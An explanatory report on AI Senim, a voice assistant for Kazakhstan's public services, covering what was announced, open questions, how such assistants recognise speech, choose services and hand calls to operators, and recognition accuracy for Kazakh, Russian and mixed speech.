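# AI Senim, Kazakhstan's voice assistant for public services

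## What Kazakhstan announced

AI Senim is a voice assistant for public services in Kazakhstan that understands spoken requests and answers them aloud. *Senim* means trust or confidence in Kazakh. Government for Citizens, the state corporation that runs the country's public service centres and its telephone helpline for state services, reportedly presented the assistant in October 2026 at AI & Digital Bridge, a technology forum in Astana. AI Senim is said to advise on more than 100 public services, take 25,000 to 30,000 requests a month, and resolve about 40% of them without human help.

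All of this is second-hand, and the corporation's original statement has not been found. Its wording would matter, because "resolved" can mean that callers got what they needed or only that they never reached an operator. The setting is much better documented than the assistant itself.

The forum ran from 1 to 3 October 2026 at the EXPO exhibition centre. Astana TV reported in *Астанада AI & Digital Bridge 2026 халықаралық форумы мәресіне жетті* (2026) that more than 18,000 people came. 429 speakers took part in 106 panel sessions.

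The accounts of what the country's leaders saw at the exhibition do not mention AI Senim. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev toured it on the first day, and Astana TV's *Мемлекет басшысы жасанды интеллект пен цифрландыру саласындағы жобалармен танысты* (2026) lists a model for an AI-enabled university, new functions of the national messenger Aitu and several other projects. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov toured it on the last day. His office's statement, which the news site Номад republished in *Подведены итоги форума AI & Digital Bridge 2026* (2026), covers products from the AI university QAIRU, banks, the railways and the oil company. Neither list includes a voice assistant from Government for Citizens. Little can be concluded from this, since both lists are selections and 96 start-ups and 49 IT companies were exhibiting. Official attention did go to eGov GPT, the government's AI assistant,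 which received the prize for the best government technology project from the prime minister. It takes typed or spoken requests, finds the service and completes the application.

### The service centres, 1414 and eGov

A public service centre (TsON in Russian) is an office where people apply for and collect state documents. In Kostanay, a regional capital in the north, residents come most often to register property and vehicles and to get passports and identity cards, according to *Госуслуги - без проблем* (2026) in the newspaper Время. Kostanay also has a specialised centre for drivers, with a 1.2-hectare automated track where people in three cars and a lorry can take the driving test at once.

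Front offices in the Kostanay region accepted about 176,000 applications and issued 222,000 results. If those counts cover the first half of 2026, as the article seems to mean, the offices accepted about 29,000 applications a month, roughly as many as the requests AI Senim reportedly receives in total. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because an application at a counter is different from a spoken question.

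Visits to public service centres nationwide fell by 30% in the first half of 2026 from the same period of 2025, according to gov.kz's *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT*. In the Kostanay region, residents obtained more than 441,000 services on their own in that half-year, which is 259,000 more than a year earlier and more than double the earlier total. People who apply from home have no consultant with them, so some of the questions that consultants used to answer presumably now come by telephone, though no call statistics have turned up to confirm this.

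The government is rebuilding the centres around this shift. Elliott Ahn (2026) writes in *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian*, an opinion piece for The Astana Times, that the new digital offices give 70% of their floor space to self-service terminals and a fifth to consultants. The first opened in Zhezkazgan in June 2026. In August Bektenov told the akimats, the regional and city administrations, to convert centres in every region by the end of the year. The ministry in charge counted nine digital offices on 17 November. Three weeks later, when Kostanay's opened, Время reported similar offices in 12 regions. Either three more had opened in the meantime or the two counts use different definitions. The second is quite possible, because the word "digital" has been used loosely. Kostanay got what officials called a digital service centre several years ago, the fourth in the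 country.

Visitors to the Kostanay office can get a certificate in about five minutes or obtain an electronic signature, guided by eGov GPT. Arman Kenzhegaliyev, who chairs the management board of Government for Citizens, presented it there. He said the corporation plans to reach every regional capital and large city by the end of 2026 and will then consider district centres.

People can also ask about public services by calling the Unified Contact Centre on 1414. In the spring of 2025, Government for Citizens was preparing a pilot to bring more than 30 contact centres of administrative bodies together under 1414, the news site El.kz reported in *Kazakhstan introduces AI to state services* (2025). If the pilot went ahead, an operator on 1414, or a machine answering in the operator's place, has to handle a far wider range of questions than a service centre does. No account of how the pilot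 went has turned up.

The third route to a public service is eGov, the state's online portal, and its phone app, eGov Mobile. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development launched a new version, eGov 3.0, in August 2026. Its minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, told the government that the old portal had been running at the limit of its technology, as Тастанова (2026) reported in *Незримый ассистент*. First Vice Minister Rostislav Konyashkin, speaking at a forum panel that Astana TV covered in *AI & Digital Bridge 2026* (2026), described a complete rebuild on QazTech, a shared platform that supplies infrastructure, security, development tools and ready-made components so that agencies can build services faster and to common standards.

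By August only some of the popular services had moved to the new format, and Madiyev wanted the central government bodies to speed up, because every service has to go through the same rebuilding. The stated aim is to cut unnecessary requirements and steps. Until the rebuilding is finished, the right answer to "what do I need to bring?" can change from month to month for each service, and somebody has to update any assistant that explains procedures aloud each time.

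### The voice bot of 2025

The corporation had tried to automate its phone service before AI Senim. Kenzhegaliyev announced a voice bot in the Unified Contact Centre at a government meeting that El.kz reported on 1 April 2025. The bot advised on 60 public services and provided 10.

The two numbers measure different abilities. Advising on a service means telling the caller how to get it, including which papers, office or portal page they need. The ten services that the bot could provide directly included birth certificates, certificates of no criminal record and certificates from psychiatric and addiction clinics. These look like extracts from records the state already holds. They were probably among the first because the bot only has to verify who is asking and fetch a document, without an official having to make a decision.

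The published figure of more than 100 services refers to those AI Senim can give advice on, so it is comparable to the 2025 figure of 60, not the figure of 10. It is unknown how many services AI Senim can provide, if any.

No source found so far connects AI Senim to the bot from eighteen months earlier, although both come from the same corporation, their tasks sound similar and AI Senim's list of services is longer. AI Senim could instead have developed from the "consultant with AI elements" that Kenzhegaliyev also promised in 2025 for the self-service zones of the service centres. At the terminals of the new digital offices, that role is now filled by eGov GPT, which, as Ahn notes, people can speak to as well as type to. The ability to talk therefore does not by itself distinguish AI Senim from eGov GPT, and the term "voice assistant" does not establish whether AI Senim works over the telephone.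 It could be the old bot with a better model, a replacement that a new contractor built from scratch, or a separate product. Until the corporation says which, the increase from 60 services to more than 100 is not evidence of how fast one system grew.

### What is still unknown

The Russian- and English-language coverage found for this report leaves out several basic facts about AI Senim. Some may well be on the corporation's website, in reports by the news agency Qazinform or in the Kazakh-language press, so the gaps below don't show that the corporation has refused to answer.

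- Which channel it works on. It may answer 1414, another number, an app or a terminal in a service centre.
- When it began taking requests, and which months the figure of 25,000 to 30,000 covers.
- Who built it, and which speech recognition and language models it uses.
- Whether it handles Kazakh and Russian equally well, and what it does when a caller mixes them.
- Which 100 or so services it advises on, and whether it can complete an application for any of them.
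- What the corporation counts as one request, and what it counts as resolved.
- What happens to the other 60% or so: whether an operator takes over on the same call, whether the caller has to ring again, or whether some simply hang up.
- How often its answers are wrong, and whether anyone outside the corporation has tested it.
- What it records, how long it keeps the recordings and whether it can look up a caller's personal data.
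- How it relates to eGov GPT. The government has told central bodies to stop building their own AI agents for citizens unless they connect them to eGov GPT, according to Ahn. Whether that order reaches a state corporation, and whether AI Senim complies with it, is unclear.

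## How a voice assistant handles a call

A parent calls a public-service line and asks how to get a birth certificate. To answer, the software has to detect the end of the question, convert the speech to text, identify the service the parent means, find the official rule, word a reply and speak it. It also has to decide whether to keep the call or pass it to a human operator, a transfer called handover. No description of AI Senim's design was found, so the call below shows how such assistants work in general. The measurements come from other systems, mostly abroad, and some are from text chat.

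### Hearing the question

Voice assistants usually wait for silence to tell that a caller has finished. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from Salesforce's AI research group, sets the wait at 0.7 seconds. A longer wait cuts off fewer people who pause to think, but it delays every reply.

*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) measured the compromise in Turkish, which like Kazakh puts the verb last and carries much of its grammar in suffixes. In six recorded video calls, the median pause inside a speaker's turn lasted half a second. To interrupt at most one such pause in ten, a system would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every finished turn. A language model trained to judge from the words alone whether the speaker was done shortened that wait by less than a tenth of a second at the same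 interruption rate. The task is hard because speakers can pause after a complete sentence and then continue it, as when a parent says "I need a birth certificate", pauses, and adds "for my son, we lost the old one".

The sound of a caller's voice also helps show whether the caller has finished speaking. In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar (2026) used 116 Tamil telephone conversations to train detectors that work from the last eight seconds of audio and need no transcript. An existing open detector not trained on Tamil judged 70% of test clips correctly and mistook 36% of unfinished turns for finished ones. The better of the new detectors judged 86% correctly, and it runs in under 150 milliseconds on a laptop processor. When Santhoshkumar replayed the same calls through the software a live system would use, accuracy dropped by 2.6 points. A voice assistant whose detector has not been trained on Kazakh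 would probably interrupt Kazakh-speaking callers fairly often.

Speech recognition software can start transcribing while the parent is still talking and revise its draft as more sound arrives. In the Salesforce tests, the median delay before the final transcript was between 337 and 509 milliseconds. Accuracy is the bigger worry, because Whisper large-v3, a widely used recogniser, had a word error rate of 19.4% on the Turkish calls, or about 19 wrong, missing or added words for every hundred spoken.

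Most speech recognition errors do no harm. The assistant can still handle a request if the software garbles "hello, could you tell me", but if it turns "birth" into "marriage", every later step works on the wrong question. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, fed synthetic English speech in four accents to systems that look up answers in documents. On one of the three question sets, errors in names and other key terms accounted for 87–96% of the cases in which answers got worse. More elaborate search methods did better overall than simple ones, but recognition errors reduced their performance more. Recognition is even harder for Kazakh and for Kazakh mixed with Russian.

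### Finding the right service

A parent who asks "How do I get a birth certificate?" may want to register a newborn or to replace a lost certificate. These are separate services, and they are likely to require different documents.

Software usually identifies the service a caller wants by comparing the transcript with a catalogue. *VISAGENT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on China's 114 hotline that chooses among separate programs, each handling one kind of service. A language model given the whole list of 319 programs chose correctly 98–99% of the time but took eight to ten seconds. In a two-step version, a small classifier first picked a broad field, such as medicine or government affairs, and the language model then chose only within that field. This took less than a second and got all 100 test requests right, though with so few requests the true error rate could still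 be around 3%. With 100 programs, close to the number of services AI Senim reportedly covers, the one-step version took between one and four seconds, which is already long for a telephone call.

Calls are harder to handle when two services fit about equally well, or none does. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes a text assistant on a government portal for the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. The assistant scores the procedures that best match a question. It answers if one is clearly ahead and offers a choice if several are close. If nothing fits, or the matter belongs to the federal or municipal authorities, it tells the person that it cannot help. On 200 test questions, the full system wrongly turned away 3% of those about procedures in its catalogue, compared with 29% for a simpler version that could only answer or refuse.

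An assistant that asks for clarification too readily will lose callers. In live use, 16 of the 30 people who were shown a menu of procedures left without replying, though some may have had what they needed, since the right procedure was often already at the top. A spoken question such as "Is this for a newborn, or to replace a lost certificate?" is also easier to answer than a list on a screen.

### Finding the rule and wording the answer

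Once the software has identified a replacement certificate as the service needed, it has to find the fee, the required documents and the place to apply. A language model can generate these details from patterns it learned in training, but they may be out of date because fees and requirements keep changing after training ends. The model may also mix up one country's rules with another's. Relying on training alone would be especially unreliable in Kazakhstan, where agencies are rebuilding their services one after another.

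The alternative is retrieval, in which the software searches a text that officials keep up to date and answers from what it finds. Portugal's assistant on the gov.pt portal works this way. According to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026), it draws on pages covering more than 2,300 public services, including the registration of a newborn. Tlaxcala keeps 1,143 records, one per procedure, with separate fields for cost, processing time, requirements, address and opening hours. When Cruz Degante added the state's telephone directory to the same index, the share of questions for which the right procedure came first fell from 92% to 85%, because short directory entries with the same acronyms pushed the procedures down the ranking.

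Retrieval still depends on accurate records. If nobody corrects the record when a fee changes, the assistant will read out the old fee, even if the source is otherwise reliable.

The next choice is between a scripted answer and one that a language model composes. Scripts suit a small catalogue, such as that of Kenes, an earlier robot on 1414. Kenes was in test mode and covered only the ten most common requests when National Information Technologies' *Robot Kenes consults citizens on public services* described it. A hundred services in two languages would need at least 200 scripts, and more if they had variants for cases such as unmarried parents or a birth abroad. A language model can adapt its wording to such details, but it can also get them wrong.

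Tlaxcala's system combines the two methods. In about nine of ten cases, it fills a fixed template from the record or gives a standard reply, such as a menu or a refusal. A small language model writes the other replies. The median template or standard reply took 0.445 seconds and the median model-written reply took 20 seconds, but most of that gap comes from the state's modest server, which has no graphics processors. On better hardware, the Salesforce team's model began producing text in about a third of a second. Control is a stronger reason than speed to use templates, since a lawyer can approve one before any caller hears it.

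When the model writes the answer, a second program compares every sum of money in it with the sums in the retrieved record. If one doesn't appear there, the template replaces the whole answer. This check caught all 40 false amounts that the developer planted. Auditors also found no invented fees in 40 real answers written by the model, although a sample that small can't rule out a true rate of almost 9%. Cruz Degante, who designed the system, notes that the check will still pass a correct amount attached to the wrong item, the fee for the wrong procedure, and a fee that is out of date.

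### Speaking, and how long the caller waits

Speech synthesis, which turns the written answer into sound, can start before the whole answer is ready. In the Salesforce design, a small program collects the model's words and sends each sentence on for synthesis as soon as it is complete, so the parent hears the first sentence while the model is still writing the next. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this overlap cuts the delay from 1.6 seconds to 0.9, and they measured 0.755 seconds in a test.

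That last figure is exactly the sum of three parts: 296 milliseconds until the model's first word, 143 to complete a sentence and 316 to synthesise it. It therefore seems to leave out speech recognition and the 0.7 seconds of silence. With both included, the parent would wait roughly 1.5 to 1.8 seconds, depending on how much of the recognition happens during the silence. *X-Talk* (2025), which describes another system made of separate components, also excludes a half-second silence wait from its results, but VISAGENT's average of 1.05 seconds includes a silence wait of 0.8 seconds.

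All of this assumes a chain of separate components that recognise the speech, work out the answer and speak it. The alternative is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound directly. *Conversation Coach* (2026) compared one system of each kind in a tool for practising difficult workplace conversations. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen voice systems on simulated calls to an electricity company. Both found speech-to-speech generally faster.

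| System | Delay before the first sound | Includes the wait for silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, Qiu and colleagues | 0.76 s | Apparently not |
| Speech-to-speech, Wang and colleagues | 1.05 s | Yes |
| Speech-to-speech, *Conversation Coach* | 1.4 s | Not stated |
| Chain, *Conversation Coach* | 4.2 s | Not stated |
| Six speech-to-speech models, Meyer and colleagues | 1.6–2.7 s | Yes |
| Eight chains, Meyer and colleagues | 2.0–5.3 s | Yes |

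The advantage in accuracy has shifted from chains to speech-to-speech systems within a year. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) found chains consistently better at operating other software on the caller's behalf, especially at filling in the details correctly. In the electricity-company test of September 2026, the four best systems were all speech-to-speech. The leader completed 45% of the calls and the best chain 36%. However, six of the eight chains ran on the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so part of the gap probably comes from that model rather than the architecture.

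The cheapest chains still cost less, at about 5 cents a call compared with about 20 cents for each of the three leaders. At 30,000 calls a month, the upper end of AI Senim's reported volume, the total would be about $1,600 compared with about $6,300, before telephone charges.

An official helpline has better reasons than price to consider a chain. The transcript between the steps lets staff see what the software recognized and provides the text that a check like Tlaxcala's needs. Speech-to-speech models can also get exact values wrong. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example in which such a model identified the type of request correctly but replaced "rap" with "rock". The paper also gives examples of the reverse, where a recognition error made the chain misinterpret a request that the speech model identified correctly. VISAGENT combines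 parts of both approaches, using a speech-to-speech model to talk to the caller and a parallel branch to produce a transcript for choosing the service.

Hosting can also limit the choice, because a government that wants to keep callers' voices on its own servers needs a model that runs well there. In the Salesforce tests, published in March 2026, the speech-to-speech model Qwen3-Omni answered in 0.7 seconds through its developer's cloud. But the complete model took 146 seconds on Salesforce's own hardware, because no fast software for running it there was available yet.

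Neither design copes well with a television in the background. Across all fourteen of Meyer's systems, completion fell from 39% in a quiet room to 9% with a news programme playing. Some systems answered the broadcast as if it were the caller, or broke off their own replies because of it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found chains more robust to background noise, but it compared them with only two speech models. Parents commonly phone from the living room, so a test in a quiet office would greatly overstate how well the assistant handles calls.

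### How errors multiply

Each step can work well most of the time while the whole call still fails quite often. Suppose, as an illustration, that the software understands the parent's words 90% of the time, then picks the right service in 90% of those cases, and then gives the right rule in 95% of what remains. The chance that all three succeed is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.77.

Nearly one caller in four gets a wrong answer or none, although no step fails more than one time in ten. Multiplying the three success rates gives the exact overall rate only if each rate covers just the calls in which the earlier steps succeeded. If each step was measured separately, the overall rate could be anywhere from 75%, if no call fails at more than one step, to 90%, if the failures overlap completely. If the rates can be multiplied, making the last step perfect would raise the overall rate to 81%, as would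 raising either of the weaker steps from 90% to 95%.

Several requests in one call have a similar effect. A parent who asks about the certificate, then child benefit, then a clinic is a harder case than three parents with one question each. While preparing their test, Meyer and colleagues ran a trial agent that completed 84% of calls with a single request. Multiplying that rate for each additional request predicts 70%, 59% and 50% for two, three and four requests. The agent completed 74%, 63% and 25%. The first two results are close to the prediction, but the third is far enough below it that something else must have gone wrong too. In the main test, agents sometimes lost track of an action the caller had already confirmed when the caller moved on to the next request. The longer calls also contained different requests, so the comparison is rough.

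The speech layer alone greatly reduces the share of tasks an assistant completes. In *τ-Voice* (2026), two text models completed 76% and 82% of a set of customer-service tasks. Voice systems completed 42–68% of them with clean audio and 29–43% with background noise, varied accents and natural interruptions.

The simplest way to correct an error is to repeat the request back to the caller: "You want to replace a lost birth certificate, is that right?" If this caught every error in the first two steps, and a second attempt succeeded as often as the first, each of those steps would reach 99% and the whole call 93%. In practice, callers will miss some errors, and some will hang up. Repeating the request is most useful when a mistake would send the caller on a wasted trip, and least useful when the match is already clear.

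### Passing the call to an operator

However well the assistant works, it should pass some calls to an operator. If the recogniser has low confidence in the words, or two services still score about equally after a clarifying question, an operator is better than another guess. The assistant should also transfer the call after repeated failures. Two failed attempts at the same question seems a sensible limit, though the exact number is a matter of judgement. A caller who asks for a person should get one straight away, without having to explain why. Some subjects also need a person even when the software's confidence is high. A request for a birth certificate, for example, can involve an adoption, a paternity dispute or a child who has died.

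The best evidence on when an AI hands over to a person comes from text chat. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 11,069 chats that an AI system handled for customers of the Chinese shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with a worker supervising each one. Monitoring software handed the chat to the worker in 44% of cases because the request went beyond what the AI could do, and in 9% because the customer showed frustration or doubt. Workers stepped in on their own initiative in 12%, and the remaining 35% had no handover.

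The researchers then matched these chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start. After handovers for technical reasons, the chats took longer, but customers gave the same ratings and were no more likely to come back about the same problem. After handovers prompted by frustration, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who came back was six percentage points higher. These handovers came late in the chat, and the workers who took over then wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. When workers had chosen to step in earlier, ratings were 0.52 points lower.

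The authors conclude that early intervention matters, which is plausible, but their matching cannot prove it. They compared chats in which the customer became frustrated with ordinary chats that began alike, so some of the difference may come from harder problems or less patient customers. Either way, a failed second attempt is a better main trigger for intervention on a telephone line than anger, because it comes sooner and is easier to detect. It will often be a recognition failure, and *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites call-centre evidence linking such failures to more complaints and more requests for a person.

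None of these triggers works when the assistant is wrong and the caller believes it. In Meyer's test, the simulated callers considered 2,072 calls successful, but 54% of those had failed. The callers heard an assurance but could not see whether the software had fulfilled it. Only a check of the calls afterwards will find such cases.

When a call is being handed to a person, the caller should be told so and told why, as *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends, and should not have to start again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the person taking over needs, including the original request word for word, the reason for the handover and a next step clearly marked as a suggestion. For the parent's call, the operator would also want to see which service the software picked, which documents it has already read out, the language of the call and whether the caller has passed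 an identity check.

Commercial products already pass on much of this. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the conversation history to the human representative and that Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. It adds that neither product checks whether the recipient has understood the material. On a live call the operator has perhaps a few seconds to read, so a short summary is more useful than a full transcript. But speech recognition errors will carry over into the summary, so the operator should confirm the request in one sentence before acting on it.

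A handover also requires an available operator. In July 2026, *Ministry of Economy Launches Ukraine’s First AI Voice Assistant* (Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine, 2026) announced a pilot on the State Employment Service's hotline, partly so that callers get an answer when operators can't pick up, for instance during air raid alerts. If an assistant can't resolve a call at such times, or at night, the most it can do is take the caller's number and leave the same notes for an operator, who can call back.

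## Understanding callers in Kazakh and Russian

People who phone a helpline in Kazakhstan may speak Kazakh, Russian or a mixture of the two, and speech recognition works much better for Russian. On everyday speech, one of the best open models of 2026 has a word error rate of about 16% in Kazakh and 6% in Russian. No error rate for AI Senim was found in either language, but tests of other systems suggest what its developers could expect.

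### What word error rate measures

To calculate word error rate, testers compare the software's transcript with what the speaker actually said. They add up the wrong words (S), the missing words (D) and the extra words (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says, "Hello, I need a certificate of no criminal record, please." If the software drops "hello" and "please", it makes two errors in ten words, an error rate of 20%, but the request is still clear. If it only mistakes "criminal" for "clinical", the rate is 10%, but the assistant may explain how to get a certificate from a psychiatric clinic. Words the software adds also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. *Using Songs to Improve Kazakh Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yeshpanov, 2026) reports a rate of 166.5% on Kazakh podcasts for Whisper large-v3 Turbo, a faster version of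 the Whisper recogniser.

Kazakh word error rates look worse partly because the words are long. *KazMorphLM* (Karabaliyev and Kolesnikova, 2026) gives the example *kitaptarymda*, "in my books", which combines *kitap* (book) with endings for the plural, "my" and "in". One wrong letter in the last ending makes the whole word wrong, so the error rate for that phrase is 100%. In English, getting "in" wrong would be one error in three words.

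Counting wrong characters instead of wrong words reduces this effect. Makhataeva, Atymtay and colleagues, in *Multilingual Automatic Speech Recognition Interface for Typing*, asked 38 people to read short texts aloud to a version of Whisper adapted to Kazakh. The word error rate was 26.3% in Kazakh and 11.9% in Russian, but the character error rates were only 5.3% and 3.8%. Judging by the reported word lengths, a wrong Kazakh word contained about one and a half wrong characters on average. (The paper's abstract says that error rates did not differ significantly between languages. Its results section shows that they did.)

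Some of those errors may be only missing commas or capitals, because the researchers compared the raw transcript with the text on the screen. One model Yeshpanov tested had an error rate of 56.2% on a set of Kazakh sentences when punctuation and capitals counted, and 12.5% when they didn't.

A helpline can often identify the service from the stem of a word, even if it gets the ending wrong. But some endings are essential. For example, *aldym* means "I received" and *almadym* means "I did not receive", so losing one syllable reverses what a caller says about a benefit payment.

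### Why Kazakh is harder

The main problem is a shortage of transcribed recordings for training recognition models. According to *Shala Kazakh* (Talap, 2025), a master's thesis at Nazarbayev University in Astana, the first Whisper models had 12 hours of transcribed Kazakh in a training set of 680,000 hours. More transcribed Kazakh is available now, but still less than Russian or English. *GigaAM Multilingual* (Kuzmenko, Maximenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from the Russian company SaluteDevices. The model's final stage of training used about 26,700 hours of English, 5,100 hours of Russian and 1,900 hours of Kazakh from real speakers.

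The team added 7,900 hours of Kazakh read by synthetic voices to the training data. Synthetic speech is easy to produce, but it lacks the hesitations and background noise of a real call. When the team stopped these recordings from dominating the training, the error rate on everyday Kazakh fell from 17.4% to 15.8%.

Suffixes make the shortage worse, because a Kazakh noun can have more than a hundred forms and many of them may be missing from a model's training data. Multilingual recognisers also write words in pieces, and each extra piece is another chance to make a mistake. *BuzzASR* (2026) reports that the multilingual vocabulary it used for comparison splits the average Kazakh word into 4.9 pieces and the average Russian word into 2.3. A vocabulary designed for Kazakh alone needs only 1.3 pieces per word.

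Local names and official terms cause further errors. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had synthetic voices read news from Kazakhstan, then transcribed the audio with a speech recogniser. The word error rate was 34% in Kazakh, 9% in Russian and 7% in English. The Kazakh figure overstates the recogniser's errors because the synthetic voice also made mistakes. For instance, it pronounced the city of Oskemen as "Askemin", and the recogniser transcribed the word as pronounced. The researchers also point out that words such as *akimat* are rare in multilingual training data, and callers to a government helpline use them all the time.

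Little is known about how regional accents affect recognition. None of the tests described here gives separate results by region, and the available recordings cover the country unevenly. The Kazakh Speech Dataset, which Talap used, contains 554 hours from 873 speakers. About 43% of them came from the south and 9% from the centre. Age may be a bigger problem for a helpline, because 64% of the speakers were between 18 and 23 and only 8% were over 33. A model trained mainly on young voices could do noticeably worse with pensioners.

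Traditional telephone lines also cut off sound above about 3,400 hertz, while models such as Whisper are trained on recordings that include frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Much of the difference between consonants such as *s* and *f* is in the range these lines remove. Newer connections carry more of it, but a helpline has no control over which phones its callers use.

### Datasets and results

Most of the public recordings come from the Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University. *A Crowdsourced Open-Source Kazakh Speech Corpus and Initial Speech Recognition Baseline* (Khassanov, Mussakhojayeva and colleagues, 2020) describes the institute's first Kazakh Speech Corpus, which had 332 hours of speech. The best model trained on it had an error rate of 8.7%. *KSC2* (Mussakhojayeva, Khassanov and Varol, 2022) presents a successor about three times as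 large, which includes news broadcasts, radio and television programmes, parliamentary speeches and podcasts. According to Talap, the first model trained on the larger corpus had an error rate of 15.6%. That is nearly twice the earlier rate, presumably because the new test included unscripted speech.

Accuracy still depends on the kind of speech more than on almost anything else. When Yeshpanov tested a version of Whisper that volunteers had trained on KSC2, its error rate was 4.9% on television news and 6.0% on parliamentary speeches, but 13.7% on talk shows and 18.8% on podcasts. Callers sound more like podcast guests than newsreaders, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a 5% error rate for a system whose error rate on calls is three or four times higher.

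Tests on read speech can also hide large differences between models. On FLEURS, a standard set of sentences read aloud, GigaAM Multilingual had an error rate of 4.4% in Kazakh, and its closest open competitor, Omnilingual, had 6.6%. On everyday speech, the rates were 15.8% and 32.2%. GigaAM's developers collected the everyday recordings themselves, which may favour their model. They also left out any sample whose transcript contained digits, so the results are weak evidence of how well either model recognises the identity numbers, dates and sums of money that callers read out.

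| Model and source | Speech | Kazakh | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaAM Multilingual, Kuzmenko and colleagues | Sentences read aloud | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GigaAM Multilingual, Kuzmenko and colleagues | Everyday speech | 15.8% | 6.0% |
| Whisper large-v3, Kuzmenko and colleagues | Everyday speech | 65.2% | 10.1% |
| Whisper adapted by ISSAI, Makhataeva and colleagues | Standard benchmark | 8.8% | 6.2% |
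| Whisper adapted by ISSAI, Makhataeva and colleagues | Short texts read by 38 people | 26.3% | 11.9% |
| Whisper trained on KSC2, Yeshpanov | Television news | 4.9% | Not tested |
| Whisper trained on KSC2, Yeshpanov | Podcasts | 18.8% | Not tested |

If a request depends on two key words, and each has the average chance of being wrong, the everyday figures imply that GigaAM would get both right roughly 71% of the time in Kazakh (0.842 × 0.842) and 88% in Russian (0.94 × 0.94). The Kazakh figure may be too low, because a word with a wrong ending is often still usable, or too high, because key words tend to be the names and official terms that recognisers get wrong most often.

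Whisper is unsuitable for Kazakh without extra training, and some of its errors are hard to notice. *TRILOGUE* (2026) gives an example in which a person read aloud a sentence about the respect that Kenesary, a Kazakh leader, had won as a brave warrior. Whisper transcribed it as a short, unrelated phrase with the dates "1847-1847". A transcript like this gives a language model no obvious sign of an error, so the model may answer a question the caller did not ask.

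### Kazakh mixed with Russian

Many people in Kazakhstan mix Russian into their Kazakh, a habit called *shala* (roughly "half") Kazakh. Speakers commonly switch languages in the middle of a sentence, which is harder for software to handle than a switch between sentences. ISSAI's multilingual models of 2021 could handle only switches between sentences, as *A Study of Multilingual End-to-End Speech Recognition for Kazakh, Russian, and English* (2021) acknowledges.

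Speakers also mix Kazakh and Russian within a single word. *KazakhTTS2* (2022), which describes recordings for building synthetic Kazakh voices, mentions Kazakh stems with Russian suffixes and the reverse. A caller might ask *spravkany qalai alamyn?*, "how do I get the certificate?", adding a Kazakh ending to the Russian word *spravka*. The Kazakh word is *anyqtama*, and a service catalogue may well list only that.

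Talap collected 52 hours of mixed Kazakh-Russian speech from TikTok to train and test a recogniser. A version of Whisper trained first on Kazakh and then on part of the TikTok recordings had a word error rate of 48.8%. Adding 110 hours of ordinary Russian between those two steps lowered it to 36.0%, still more than one word in three. Some of these errors are probably differences in spelling, because mixed speech has no agreed written form. The recordings are of jokes, casual talk and live streams, which may be harder to transcribe than a question about a document.

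The only test found on Kazakh call-centre recordings is much older. In *Impact of Using a Bilingual Model on Kazakh–Russian Code-Switching Speech Recognition*, Ubskii, Matveev and Minker (2019) used the speech of call-centre operators, in which about one word in ten was Russian. A recogniser trained only on these recordings got 59.5% of the Russian words wrong. Adding Russian recordings to the training data reduced this to 44.8%, but the bilingual model had a higher error rate on purely Russian speech than a Russian-only model (37.4% against 31.9%).

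Those levels are out of date, but the benefit of adding Russian agrees with Talap's result. The loss of accuracy for Russian speakers seems to have become small. When Kuzmenko and colleagues gave Central Asian languages a larger share of the early training, the average error rate fell from 12.3% to 11.4% in Kazakh and rose only from 4.6% to 4.7% in Russian.

Several local companies and institutes offer products that might suit a helpline. Astana Hub, a technology park, says a model by the company Cybernet AI is accurate on mixed Turkic and Russian speech in public services, but the announcement found for this report gives no error rates. ISSAI's transcription product MangiSoz has a setting for telephone recordings, according to ISSAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), but it has no published accuracy score for calls. It is unknown whether AI Senim uses either product.

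### Language models for the answers

Once the software has a transcript, a language model may have to interpret it and word the reply, and text that mixes Kazakh and Russian is difficult at this stage too. *Low-resource Machine Translation for Code-switched Kazakh-Russian Language Pair* (2025) presented the first public set of mixed sentences with translations. Its best model scored 16.5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, although human judges preferred the model's output to that of a commercial system. Translation is a stricter task than working out which service someone wants, so the low score doesn't mean that an assistant would fail.

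ISSAI's KAZ-LLM, released in late 2024, works in Kazakh, Russian and English. Nazarbayev University says the institute trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on more than 150 billion tokens of text. Both are based on Meta's Llama models. The public licence allows only non-commercial use, so a state corporation would have to check whether it covers a helpline. In November 2025 ISSAI released Qolda, which has 4 billion parameters and is small enough that it could run on the corporation's own servers. In the institute's own tests, Qolda matches the larger KAZ-LLM in Kazakh and Russian.

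A larger ISSAI model, Oylan, supports retrieval, so it could answer from the official record of fees and requirements. An answer in fluent Kazakh can still be wrong, which is one reason Elliott Ahn calls for testing eGov GPT in both Kazakh and Russian.

### What a helpline can do

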